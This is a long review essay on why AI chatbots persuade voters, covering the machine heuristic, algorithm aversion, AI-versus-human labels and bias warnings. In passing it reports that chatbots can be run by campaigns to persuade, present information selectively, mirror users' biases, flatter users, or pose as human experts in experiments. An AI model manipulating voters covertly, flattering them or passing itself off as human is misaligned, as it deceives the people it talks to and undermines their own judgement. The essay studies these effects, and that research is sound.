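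In the Canadian and Polish experiments, chatbots lost most of their persuasive effect when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts and reasons, although they were still obviously machines. This is evidence against the idea that voters defer to chatbots simply because they are machines. If voters did, a chatbot could persuade them just by saying that Mark Carney had the better economic plan.

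A weaker form of deference fits those results better. A voter may accept a chatbot's factual claims without checking them, then reach their own conclusion. On this view, the chatbot persuades people with facts, which they believe partly because they trust the source. This could also explain why policy appeals do better, if conversations about taxes contain more factual claims for voters to accept on trust than conversations about integrity do.

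### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic predates today's chatbots. Sundar (2008) set it out in *The MAIN Model*, which explains how features of digital media affect judgements of credibility. For example, when software appears to have chosen news stories, people may assume that the choice is free of ideological bias.

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested a version of this idea with 160 people who made airline reservations through either a human or a machine agent. People were more willing to reveal their credit card details to the machine. Those who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more willing than others to reveal them to the machine, but this belief made no difference to what people told the human agent. The study was about card security, not politics, but its design is good because it shows that the belief mattered specifically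 for machines.

The heuristic that machines are accurate and impartial does not clearly predict that chatbots will be more persuasive on policy than on character. Someone who thinks machines are accurate has good reason to trust a chatbot's account of what a tax would raise. But someone who thinks machines are impartial might value that even more on questions of character. Nearly everyone who comments on Donald Trump's honesty has taken a side, so a neutral opinion would be unusual. The heuristic predicts an advantage for policy only if people care more about accuracy than impartiality, or believe that a machine can't assess character at all.

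### Preferring algorithms, and avoiding them

Experiments on advice give more direct evidence about which questions people trust machines with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise the estimate. When people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The same happened when people forecast how popular songs would be and when they predicted romantic attraction.

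In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Participants chose whether to stake their earnings on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

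The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm fail. Participants in political persuasion experiments do not see the chatbot fail either, since nobody tells them afterwards which of its claims were false. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that was always wrong lost more than half of its influence once people learned the correct answers.

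Outside experiments, some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If a chatbot tells a Missouri voter about a Senate race that isn't on the ballot, the voter can see the mistake, but hardly any voter will discover that a chatbot misstated the cost of a pension reform. Dietvorst and colleagues' results therefore suggest that errors about ballots could greatly reduce trust in chatbots, while errors about policy reduce it little.

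*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) provides the best support for a divide between policy and character. It found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs seems a more objective matter than whether Kamala Harris is compassionate.

But Logg and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm's predictions about romantic attraction, which is hardly objective either. Castelo and colleagues also found that people trusted algorithms more when a task was made to seem more objective. A chatbot can make a candidate's integrity seem more objective by discussing voting records and broken promises, much as some of the American personality chatbots did. Policy is also partly subjective, because people who agree on how much a tax would raise can still disagree about whether it is fair.

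These results also may not apply directly to politics because voters in the persuasion experiments already had opinions of their own. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals with experience in forecasting. If the same pattern holds in politics, people should defer to a chatbot least on subjects they know well and most on issues they have barely considered.

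### Having nothing to gain

People discount a speaker who stands to benefit from being believed. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) attributed an argument to either a prosecutor or a criminal. The criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, than when he argued for weaker ones.

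A chatbot isn't running for office and won't pay the tax it describes, so it may seem to have no stake in the outcome. If people trust chatbots for this reason, that trust should help appeals about a candidate's personality at least as much as appeals about policy, because voters can already get a fairly disinterested account of a tax plan from a newspaper, while the people who vouch for a candidate's honesty are usually relatives, colleagues or campaign staff.

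A chatbot's apparent neutrality can mislead. A campaign can run the chatbot, as in effect happened in the persuasion experiments, and even an ordinary chatbot can favour some candidates. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who has studied AI persuasion, told The New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. David Rand, who used AI to choose candidates in a school board election, pointed out in the same article that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. A liberal and a conservative could therefore each think that a neutral adviser had agreed with them.

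A chatbot may seem more neutral if it at first refuses to give a recommendation. Taylor and Johnson both got one only after a refusal, and people may see such advice as more scrupulous than advice given at once. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by having a chatbot refuse the first request from a random half of its users.

### Sounding like an encyclopedia

Lack and colleagues argue that fluent, orderly text leads people to believe that the system understands what it writes. Their main concern is the "chain of thought", the written steps that some AI models produce before an answer, which can look like a person reasoning aloud. To defer to a system, people also have to believe that it knows more than they do, and confident language can give that impression. Lack and colleagues don't claim that seeming human is enough (few people would ask a random stranger to calculate a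 dose of medicine). As an example of unchecked reliance, they cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its source, though people may also skip the link because they don't care much about the answer.

Citations can make a chatbot seem more authoritative without making its answer more reliable. In States United's tests, ChatGPT gave an average of about ten links per response. Across all the chatbots tested, about a fifth of the links led to Wikipedia or to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where material varies in reliability.

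A human expert who wrote in a chatbot's encyclopedic style should benefit from it too. The style probably favours policy messages, which can include budget figures and cite agencies. But a chatbot can also write about a person this way, giving dates, votes and court rulings. If the style earns the trust, such a message about character should do about as well as one about taxes. Lack and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

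### Past experience

People also learn to trust a device by using it. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish, whose owner soon learns whether to believe it. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and most of them have presumably had useful answers about recipes, emails or spreadsheets. People can rarely test a chatbot's claim about immigration in this way, so their trust in it may come from quite different tasks. Lack and colleagues call this the fallacy of composition, in which people infer broad competence from success at narrow tasks.

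Some of the voters in the Times article checked the chatbot's advice. Rikki Powers of Baltimore, who cut his research from about 20 hours to one, followed some of Claude's links before he voted. Rand showed his choices to friends who knew local politics better, and they endorsed his reasoning. Checks like these can justify trust, although following a few links will not reveal a candidate the chatbot left out.

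Whether using chatbots leads people to trust them more on policy than on a politician's character depends on what they have used them for. Someone who relies on one to explain insurance forms might readily trust it to explain a tax plan, and have no similar reason to trust it about a senator's honesty. But many people also ask chatbots about character and motives. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people ask AI for judgments and decisions on subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. They analysed 68,000 prompts from public collections and 140,000 donated by 52 people. In the donated prompts, requests for an outright judgment or decision became more common over time, and the donors underestimated how often they made them.

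This is evidence against the idea that people think a machine has no standing to judge character. Someone who will ask a chatbot whether a partner means well may also listen to it about a politician. The cases differ, though, because users supply the facts about their partners and have no public record to consult. Cheng and colleagues also found more of these requests among people with warmer perceptions of AI and among users of sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. Warmth, like most attitudes measured in this field, was only associated with these requests, and people may warm to AI because they have found its advice helpful.

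### Do people think chatbots are neutral experts?

People do treat chatbots as authorities on policy in some settings. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. However, the researchers built the chatbot to be nonpartisan and to rely on identified sources, so these ratings may have been accurate. They don't show that users would have trusted a partisan chatbot, or would have trusted a human less for giving the same answers.

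Germans were more doubtful in a study by Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people used a chatbot that discussed party policies and compared them with the user's views. They found it informative and easy to use, but many did not trust it because they thought such systems were not truthful or because this one did not disclose its sources. Most were still willing to use a similar chatbot again. People can evidently learn from a chatbot and be willing to use one again without regarding it as an authority.

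Election tools of this kind mostly deal with policy. The German chatbot imitated voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties using a series of policy statements. Zhu and colleagues note that these websites may not help people assess whether a candidate is trustworthy. Voters who have used them may expect election software to deal with policy, and that expectation could make policy appeals more persuasive. It would come from familiarity with the format rather than any belief about what machines can judge.

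Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues offered a similar chatbot to nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35. They found large effects on knowledge, which suggests that people take in what such chatbots tell them. People would need to do this to weigh the arguments, but they would also do it if they believed everything the chatbot said.

General attitudes are less trusting. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) reported that about four in ten Americans did not trust election information from ChatGPT in early 2024. People who doubt ChatGPT in general may still defer to it when it gives them a detailed answer about school funding. Ratings collected after the conversation have a different weakness, because good arguments can raise them, as they did among Petty and colleagues' students.

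### Trust in AI and persuasion in Canada

Measuring trust before the conversation avoids that problem. Lin and colleagues did this in Canada and used the measure in an exploratory analysis of people who talked to the ordinary chatbots. They applied a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits a sample by people's characteristics to find groups in which a treatment had larger or smaller effects. They included 19 characteristics, such as age, education, political views and everyday use of AI. Trust in AI ranked as the most important characteristic by a weighted count of the splits, and the chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI more.

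The authority explanation predicts this result, but the result can't show that trust caused the larger effects, because Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots and did not assign people's trust in AI. People who trust AI may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to persuade, such as believing strangers more readily or reading more attentively. The method can account for the other 18 measured characteristics, but not for unmeasured ones.

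Suppose a chatbot moves people who trust AI by 7 points and people who distrust it by 3. If a human sending the same messages would also move the first group by 7 points and the second by 3, people are not giving the chatbot special deference, and those who trust AI are just easier to persuade. If the human would move both groups by 3 points, trust in the machine looks much more important. Sundar and Kim could tell these cases apart because they had a human agent for comparison, but the Canadian experiment could not because it had only chatbots.

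The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and with 19 characteristics, the top one may have ranked first partly by chance. A similar analysis in Poland ranked age first, with smaller effects among older people. Trust could matter in both countries and rank differently, so this doesn't contradict the Canadian result, but it makes the ranking a poor basis for a general claim.

To find out whether trust in a chatbot affects how persuasive it is, researchers have to randomly assign participants to conditions that raise or lower that trust. Before the conversation, they could show some participants a record of the chatbot's accurate answers and others a record of its mistakes. Experiments that cast doubt on a chatbot's neutrality come close to this, and experiments that vary who participants think is speaking test the effect of the source directly.

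Even if trust in AI does make people easier to persuade, that wouldn't show whether it matters more when the subject is policy than when it is character. The Canadian conversations were all about policy, so they can't be used to compare the two. The American experiment covered both subjects, but its estimate of policy's advantage was already so uncertain that dividing the participants further by their trust in AI would make the results too noisy to interpret.

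## Telling people the chatbot is a human expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o weakened unfounded beliefs by similar amounts whether people were told they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. The 955 participants believed a conspiracy theory or some other unfounded claim, and GPT-4o argued against it. If the chatbot persuaded people because they defer to machines, it should have had less influence on those who thought they were talking to a person.

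Waldron concludes that the messages themselves persuaded people, "not a belief in the authority of AI". That is a fair reading of the experiment as far as AI is concerned, but a human expert is also an authority, so equal effects can't show that authority is irrelevant. In two other experiments, who people thought was speaking did make a difference.

### An AI or an expert

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later. It was unclear whether the effect depended on people knowing they were talking to an AI. It might have, because an AI belongs to no party or social class, and people may find it less embarrassing to admit doubts to a machine than to a person.

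Boissin and colleagues asked people to describe a belief and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and kept only those who gave a rating of at least 50. These participants then had two rounds of conversation with the model. The researchers varied the description of the speaker and, independently, the tone, which was either neutral or written to sound like a person.

Confidence fell by 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory and by 5 points among those who discussed another kind of unfounded belief, such as a pseudoscientific one, a difference of 5.1 points (95% interval 2.75 to 7.48). *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports falls of about 12 and 6 percentage points, but those figures are proportions of people's initial confidence. Neither the description nor the tone had a significant effect, alone or in combination (all p-values were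 above 0.25).

The description could have had an effect of 2 or 3 points that the experiment missed. The regression treats the description in the same way as the type of belief, and each splits the sample roughly in half, so the margin of error should be about the same, at 2.4 points. A p-value above 0.25 then means that the estimated difference was below about 1.4 points, and that the confidence interval extends no further than about 3.8 points in either direction. The average fall across all participants was about 7.6 points, so most of it can't have depended on people thinking they were talking to an AI.

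Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model without the description or the tone. That figure combines the evidence against the six terms the simpler model leaves out, including all the interactions. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be a factor of about 9, which is respectable but much weaker.

Not everyone thought the "expert" was human, and the researchers had not used the word "human". In comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Among those who revealed a view, about two thirds believed they had talked to a person. If the same was true of the whole group, the experiment understated any effect of that belief by about a third, and the 3.8-point limit should be about 5.5 points. Excluding the people who suspected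 an AI did not change the result, though that comparison is no longer randomized.

More people dropped out of the expert condition (47.5%) than the AI condition (42.7%). Boissin and colleagues checked whether this mattered by assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and still found no significant difference between the conditions. In Dolan's article, Boissin concludes only that the source was not a limiting factor in this setting, so source effects may still matter in others.

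### Removing one feature at a time

The chatbot used facts in every one of these conditions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, instead varied the conversation itself, with 1,297 people and eight versions of a debunking chat with GPT-4. Costello (2025) explains that each version removed one possible reason for the chatbot's success. Among the changes were these:

- The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, so it could no longer pass for a neutral helper.
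- They asked participants to beat the AI in a debate, which replaced a cooperative conversation with a contest.
- They told the AI only to give accurate information, and not to persuade.
- They made the AI's messages much shorter.
- They told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

Only the last change eliminated the effect. This result was the model for Lin and colleagues' ban on facts and is open to the same objection. But it does show that being an AI was not enough to persuade participants, since those in that version talked to the same AI and were not persuaded by its word alone.

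The other seven versions all reduced belief, but they may not have been equally effective. With about 160 people per version, it was easier to detect that a version worked than that it worked less well than another. So the success of the shorter messages is consistent with the contest against the debaters, where limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its effect by about 4 points, but most of the effect remained.

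The researchers also analysed the chatbot's tactics, and only reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach. Those who did not change their minds mentioned weak evidence, bias and a general scepticism about AI. Costello doubts that perceived objectivity is the main factor, but accepts that a chatbot might do better if people saw it as very neutral.

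Other experiments suggest that facts may not be essential. After someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, conspiracy theories spread before much evidence was available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in which a chatbot still reduced belief in these theories by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else. According to Costello, the chatbot did this mostly by encouraging caution and critical thinking. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* also reports weaker conspiracy beliefs among people whose chatbot had prompted them to reflect on their own uncertainty.

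Costello also describes a deep canvassing chatbot that reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations. Five weeks later, 30–40% of the shift remained. Deep canvassing did poorly in Britain, where most of the issues had little to do with prejudice.

A chatbot can thus change minds with few facts if it has another way to make people think. This fits the suspicion that the bans on facts reduced persuasion partly by removing reasoned argument as well.

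### Labels on policy messages

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, because most are false and the evidence supports the chatbot's argument. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on ordinary policy arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words on one of four subjects: geoengineering, importing medicines, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media companies. The researchers chose subjects that few people have firm opinions about.

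GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They told one group that the messages came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told another that they came from a policy expert with the same training, and did not tell the third who wrote them. To make the labels more convincing, they had participants choose a number from 1 to 10 to select their expert. The averages in the table come from the preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025).

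| Label | Share who believed it | Average change in support, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 94.6% | 9.44 |
| Policy expert | 89.3% | 10.73 |
| None | – | 9.35 |

After adjustment for initial opinions and topic, the AI label was 1.04 points less persuasive than the human one (interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more persuasive than no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Both differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the human label's advantage over the AI label grew to 1.82 points, which was close to significance (−0.10 to 3.74). Among older people, the AI label was 3.1 points less persuasive than the human one, but this was one of several subgroup analyses.

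Both author labels included the word "expert", so the experiment compares two authorities, as Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge. Whichever label people saw, the texts also cited named institutions and experts. The one about college athletes cites the governing body of college sports and a Drexel University study, and quotes a former basketball player turned television analyst. Someone who cares a great deal about authority could have trusted those sources and ignored the label. Chatbots with the British information prompt also cite studies and experts, so the same may happen in conversation.

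*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label in live conversations with 1,500 people in Britain. The newer GPT-5.6 Terra, given the British information prompt, argued for one of 60 policies. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08).

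That result measures the label's effect precisely, but it is a poor test of what people think of machines. In every group, 98–99% of participants said they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did learn something new when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed them the chatbot's instructions and revealed that it was trying to change their minds, and the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. *Just the facts* found that debunking still worked after a warning of this kind. The two results don't conflict, because half of the effect in Britain also survived the warning.

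Labels have a larger effect on images than on written arguments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the claim implied by an AI-generated image by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a picture of an event is evidence only if it is a real photograph, while the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

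### Speakers without expertise

People who respond equally to an AI and a human expert may be weighing the facts and ignoring who is speaking, or they may trust both speakers. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it also includes a speaker with no special standing.

In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans discussed with GPT-4o a false or unsupported belief that they held. The researchers told each person that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. Certainty in the belief fell under all three descriptions, and 29% of people switched to the accurate belief. Compared with the fellow-participant label, the expert label led to a significantly larger drop in certainty, but the ChatGPT label did not.

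Goel (2025) describes the study, which was partly her own, in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* She infers that the content may matter more than the speaker, although people still preferred a human expert. Both claims are plausible. Messages labeled as coming from an expert were more persuasive than those labeled as coming from a fellow participant, which is good evidence that perceived expertise can increase persuasion even when the same model writes the messages. This result doesn't establish that the expert label was more persuasive than the ChatGPT label, which would take a direct comparison of the two.

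The researchers also found no sign that ChatGPT was more persuasive to people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable, which is further evidence against the machine heuristic.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories more when it was labelled as human than as AI, though they had expected the opposite. The 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and discussed a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label, and by 5.9 points more (2.6 to 9.2) with the human label.

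The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training, and it made no difference which one participants thought they were talking to. None is an expert on vaccines, so expertise can't explain the advantage. Participants rated the human as more neutral than the AI by about half a standard deviation, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them. The cover stories may also have helped. One involved training journalists to talk about complicated topics, and people may be gentler with someone who is practising.

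The sample is also a problem, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human. That left 182 in the group, and there was no reason to remove similar people from the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, including them would have cut the human label's lead from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, the lead would have been about 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

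Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health is a more personal subject, or because people have grown warier of AI. Either explanation could be right, but the two results may not differ much. A true advantage of about 3 points from labeling the chatbot a human expert falls within Ballot and colleagues' interval, and Boissin and colleagues' data may not rule it out.

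Older research is mixed too:

- *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. Such judgements are a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind.
- *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.
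- A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes, covered 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

When the label matters, a speaker is usually more persuasive if it is called a human, and none of this evidence suggests an advantage for calling it an AI.

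The average effect of an AI label can also hide opposite reactions. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that persuasion experiments seldom measure what people believe about the chatbot before they talk to it. In transcripts from the 2024 debunking study, they found participants who dismissed it as gullible, including one who thought it took anything it was told "as the truth". Other people may imagine that it has read everything. If an AI label makes half of the participants 4 points easier to persuade and the other half 4 points harder, the average effect is zero, even though the label affected everyone. To reveal such a split, researchers could ask participants what they think a chatbot knows before randomly assigning the label.

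### Policy and character under different labels

None of the label experiments compared policy with personality, so their results can't directly explain the 1.9-point advantage of policy conversations in the American election experiment. Boissin and colleagues' participants discussed claims about the world, and the messages in the other two studies were all about policy.

On policy, there is fairly direct evidence against AI having special authority. Calling the author an expert AI rather than a human expert adds at most 0.8 points, based on Gallegos and colleagues' intervals. Compared with no label, it could add up to 2 points, which is as large as the whole policy advantage. But nearly a third of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message.

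The same gap could arise if people listened to a chatbot about taxes just as they would to a well-informed person, but discounted what it told them about a candidate's compassion because it has never met anyone. Policy messages would then persuade more than character messages even if people didn't defer to machines. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that labels may matter little for messages in a factual style and more for those in a personal one. A voter can check a budget figure whoever supplies it, but a story about being moved by a candidate's kindness loses its point if a machine tells it.

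To test this, researchers would need to label the chatbot as an AI for some people and as a human expert for others, and have it argue about both policy and character under each label. The American experiment, with 2,306 people, measured the policy advantage with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Splitting the same sample between two labels would double the margin for the difference between their policy advantages, to 3.4 points. Even if the human label eliminated the policy advantage, researchers would need about 16,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In an election with less familiar candidates, about 6,000 people would be enough if the policy advantage grew in proportion to the larger effects in Canada.

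## Warning people that the chatbot is biased

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and told some of them beforehand that it was biased against their political party. Unlike the labels "AI" and "human expert", this warning gave people a reason to think the speaker was against them. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Most of the persuasive effect remained, so perceived neutrality can't be the only thing that makes a chatbot persuasive.

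Outside an experiment, people also have to agree to talk to the chatbot. Another study found that Americans and Britons disapprove of campaigns that use chatbots but say they are about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human campaigner.

### One chatbot, four introductions

In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people on Prolific about six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants chose between each misconception and the economists' view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. The researchers kept in the study the 93% who agreed at least moderately with one or more misconceptions.

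Each participant then discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each person one of four screens:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A general warning explained that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to reduce, and advised people not to treat the answers as the final word.
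- A light party warning claimed that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of text that leaned towards the other party, which could subtly bias its answers. Republicans read about a left-wing skew and Democrats about a right-wing one.
- A strong party warning added true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump at the White House.

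The chatbot had the same instructions in all four groups, and members of the two parties read opposite descriptions of the same model. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about the chatbot.

### What the warnings did

The table shows how much agreement with the misconception fell. The general warning row uses regression results from the preprint, DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

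| Screen | Change in agreement (0–4 scale) | Difference from no warning (95% interval) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | −1.20 | – | – |
| General warning | −1.17 | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) | 2% |
| Light party warning | −0.93 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | 23% |
| Strong party warning | −0.86 | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.51) | 28% |

The 28% is the difference of 0.34 divided by the original 1.20, with an interval from 16% to 40%. The material about Altman added 0.07 points to the effect of the light warning, with a margin of error of about 0.17, so it may have added nothing.

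The published 28% is more likely to be too low than too high, because it divides a randomized difference (0.34) by a before-and-after change (1.20). The researchers had selected people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even after an unrelated chat. If 0.3 points of the fall would have happened anyway, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect from 0.90 points to 0.56, a loss of 38%.

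The warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4% of the control group ended up either not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' view. With the strong party warning, 22.1% did. That is a drop of more than a third, but it doesn't show that the warning was especially good at preventing large changes, because a modest shift in the average can move many people across a threshold. (The preprint describes these percentages as covering everyone who agreed at least moderately, which the published article corrects.)

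DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in the effect of the warning. The effect also didn't clearly depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand or how much they thought they knew about the subject. The researchers designed the study to detect an overall loss of about 25%, so it could easily have missed differences between groups.

### Arguing back

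DiGiuseppe and Robison preregistered three ways a warning might work: people might stop making an effort and write less, dismiss what the chatbot wrote, or argue with it. They measured how much each person wrote and had an AI model compare the transcripts in pairs. The model judged which person in each pair was more argumentative, meaning that they challenged the chatbot, demanded justification or offered counterarguments. In a separate run, it judged which person was more dismissive.

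An AI judge made about 60 comparisons for each of the 2,010 usable transcripts. A statistical model then turned the results into scores, much as a chess rating is calculated from wins and losses. Comparing two transcripts is easier for an AI judge than rating one out of 10, because it only has to decide which of the two people argued more.

People who read the strong party warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of becoming more dismissive, though the researchers measured dismissiveness less reliably. The researchers conclude that the pattern fits politically motivated reasoning better than it fits disengagement.

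There is good evidence that warnings don't make people disengage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found something similar in Britain when they revealed the chatbot's instructions to persuade. Participants reported counterarguing more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and wrote slightly more messages. They did not become significantly angrier, and anger was near the bottom of the scale in every group.

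The case for *motivated* resistance is weaker. If people were defending their party, the warning should have had more effect on strong partisans and on people whose misconception their own party tends to favour. DiGiuseppe and Robison found neither pattern, although their tests were not very sensitive. The warning may instead have prompted ordinary caution, as when a person asks more questions after hearing that a salesman earns commission. Researchers could distinguish caution from motivated resistance by giving warned participants strong or weak arguments, as Petty and colleagues did with their students. Caution should mainly make the weak arguments less persuasive, while a determination to resist should weaken the effect of both.

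It is also unclear whether arguing with the chatbot made people harder to persuade. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so we can tell that it caused people to argue more. But people who remain unconvinced for some other reason will also keep objecting, so their arguing could be a result of not being persuaded. Looking only at each person's first reply would reduce this problem, since the chatbot has had little time to convince them by then.

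### How much depends on seeming neutral

After a pilot with 500 people, DiGiuseppe's *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral* suggested that chatbots might cut through polarized debate "primarily due to their perceived political neutrality". The full experiment gives little support to "primarily", because people who were told that the chatbot was biased against their side still changed their beliefs 72% as much as people who weren't.

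The true contribution of neutrality could be larger than 28%, because a warning doesn't convince everyone. According to the preprint, only 76–80% of participants correctly recalled what bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. If the warning affected only people who took it in, the loss among them was about 36%. Adding the earlier allowance for milder second answers brings the loss to nearly half, though both adjustments are rough.

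On the other hand, the party warnings replaced an impression of neutrality with one of hostility, and people may discount what an opponent says even if they give no extra credit to a neutral speaker. The general warning came closer to testing the effect of neutrality alone, since it told people that no system is perfectly neutral, and it made almost no difference. However, it also reassured them by describing developers' efforts to reduce bias.

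Most of the persuasion therefore probably came from something other than the chatbot's apparent neutrality. It might have come from the arguments, or from trust in the chatbot's facts. People can trust a source's facts while suspecting it of bias, as when they believe the football results in a newspaper they consider slanted. Asking participants afterwards which of the chatbot's claims they believed would help to separate these explanations. If warned participants believed the claims but rejected the conclusion, the warning had not reduced their trust in the chatbot's facts.

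Noticing a chatbot's bias unprompted seems to protect people less than being warned about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had people talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased chatbot while forming opinions and making political decisions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that Republicans who used the liberal chatbot shifted money towards education and welfare, and that being aware of a chatbot's bias was not enough to counter its effect. But people who notice a bias may differ from those who don't, and they may notice it only after accepting some of the chatbot's arguments.

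### What the speaker is and what it wants

Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between calling the chatbot an AI and calling it an expert. This is compatible with the effect of the party warning, because the two experiments changed different beliefs about the speaker. People who have no reason to suspect either a machine or a human of an agenda may care little which one they are talking to.

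Warnings about purpose fit this explanation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this brief warning cut belief change by about half. It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general, which suggests that people became warier of being persuaded without deciding that AI was unreliable.

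| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The speaker is an AI | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI models can be biased | 2% |
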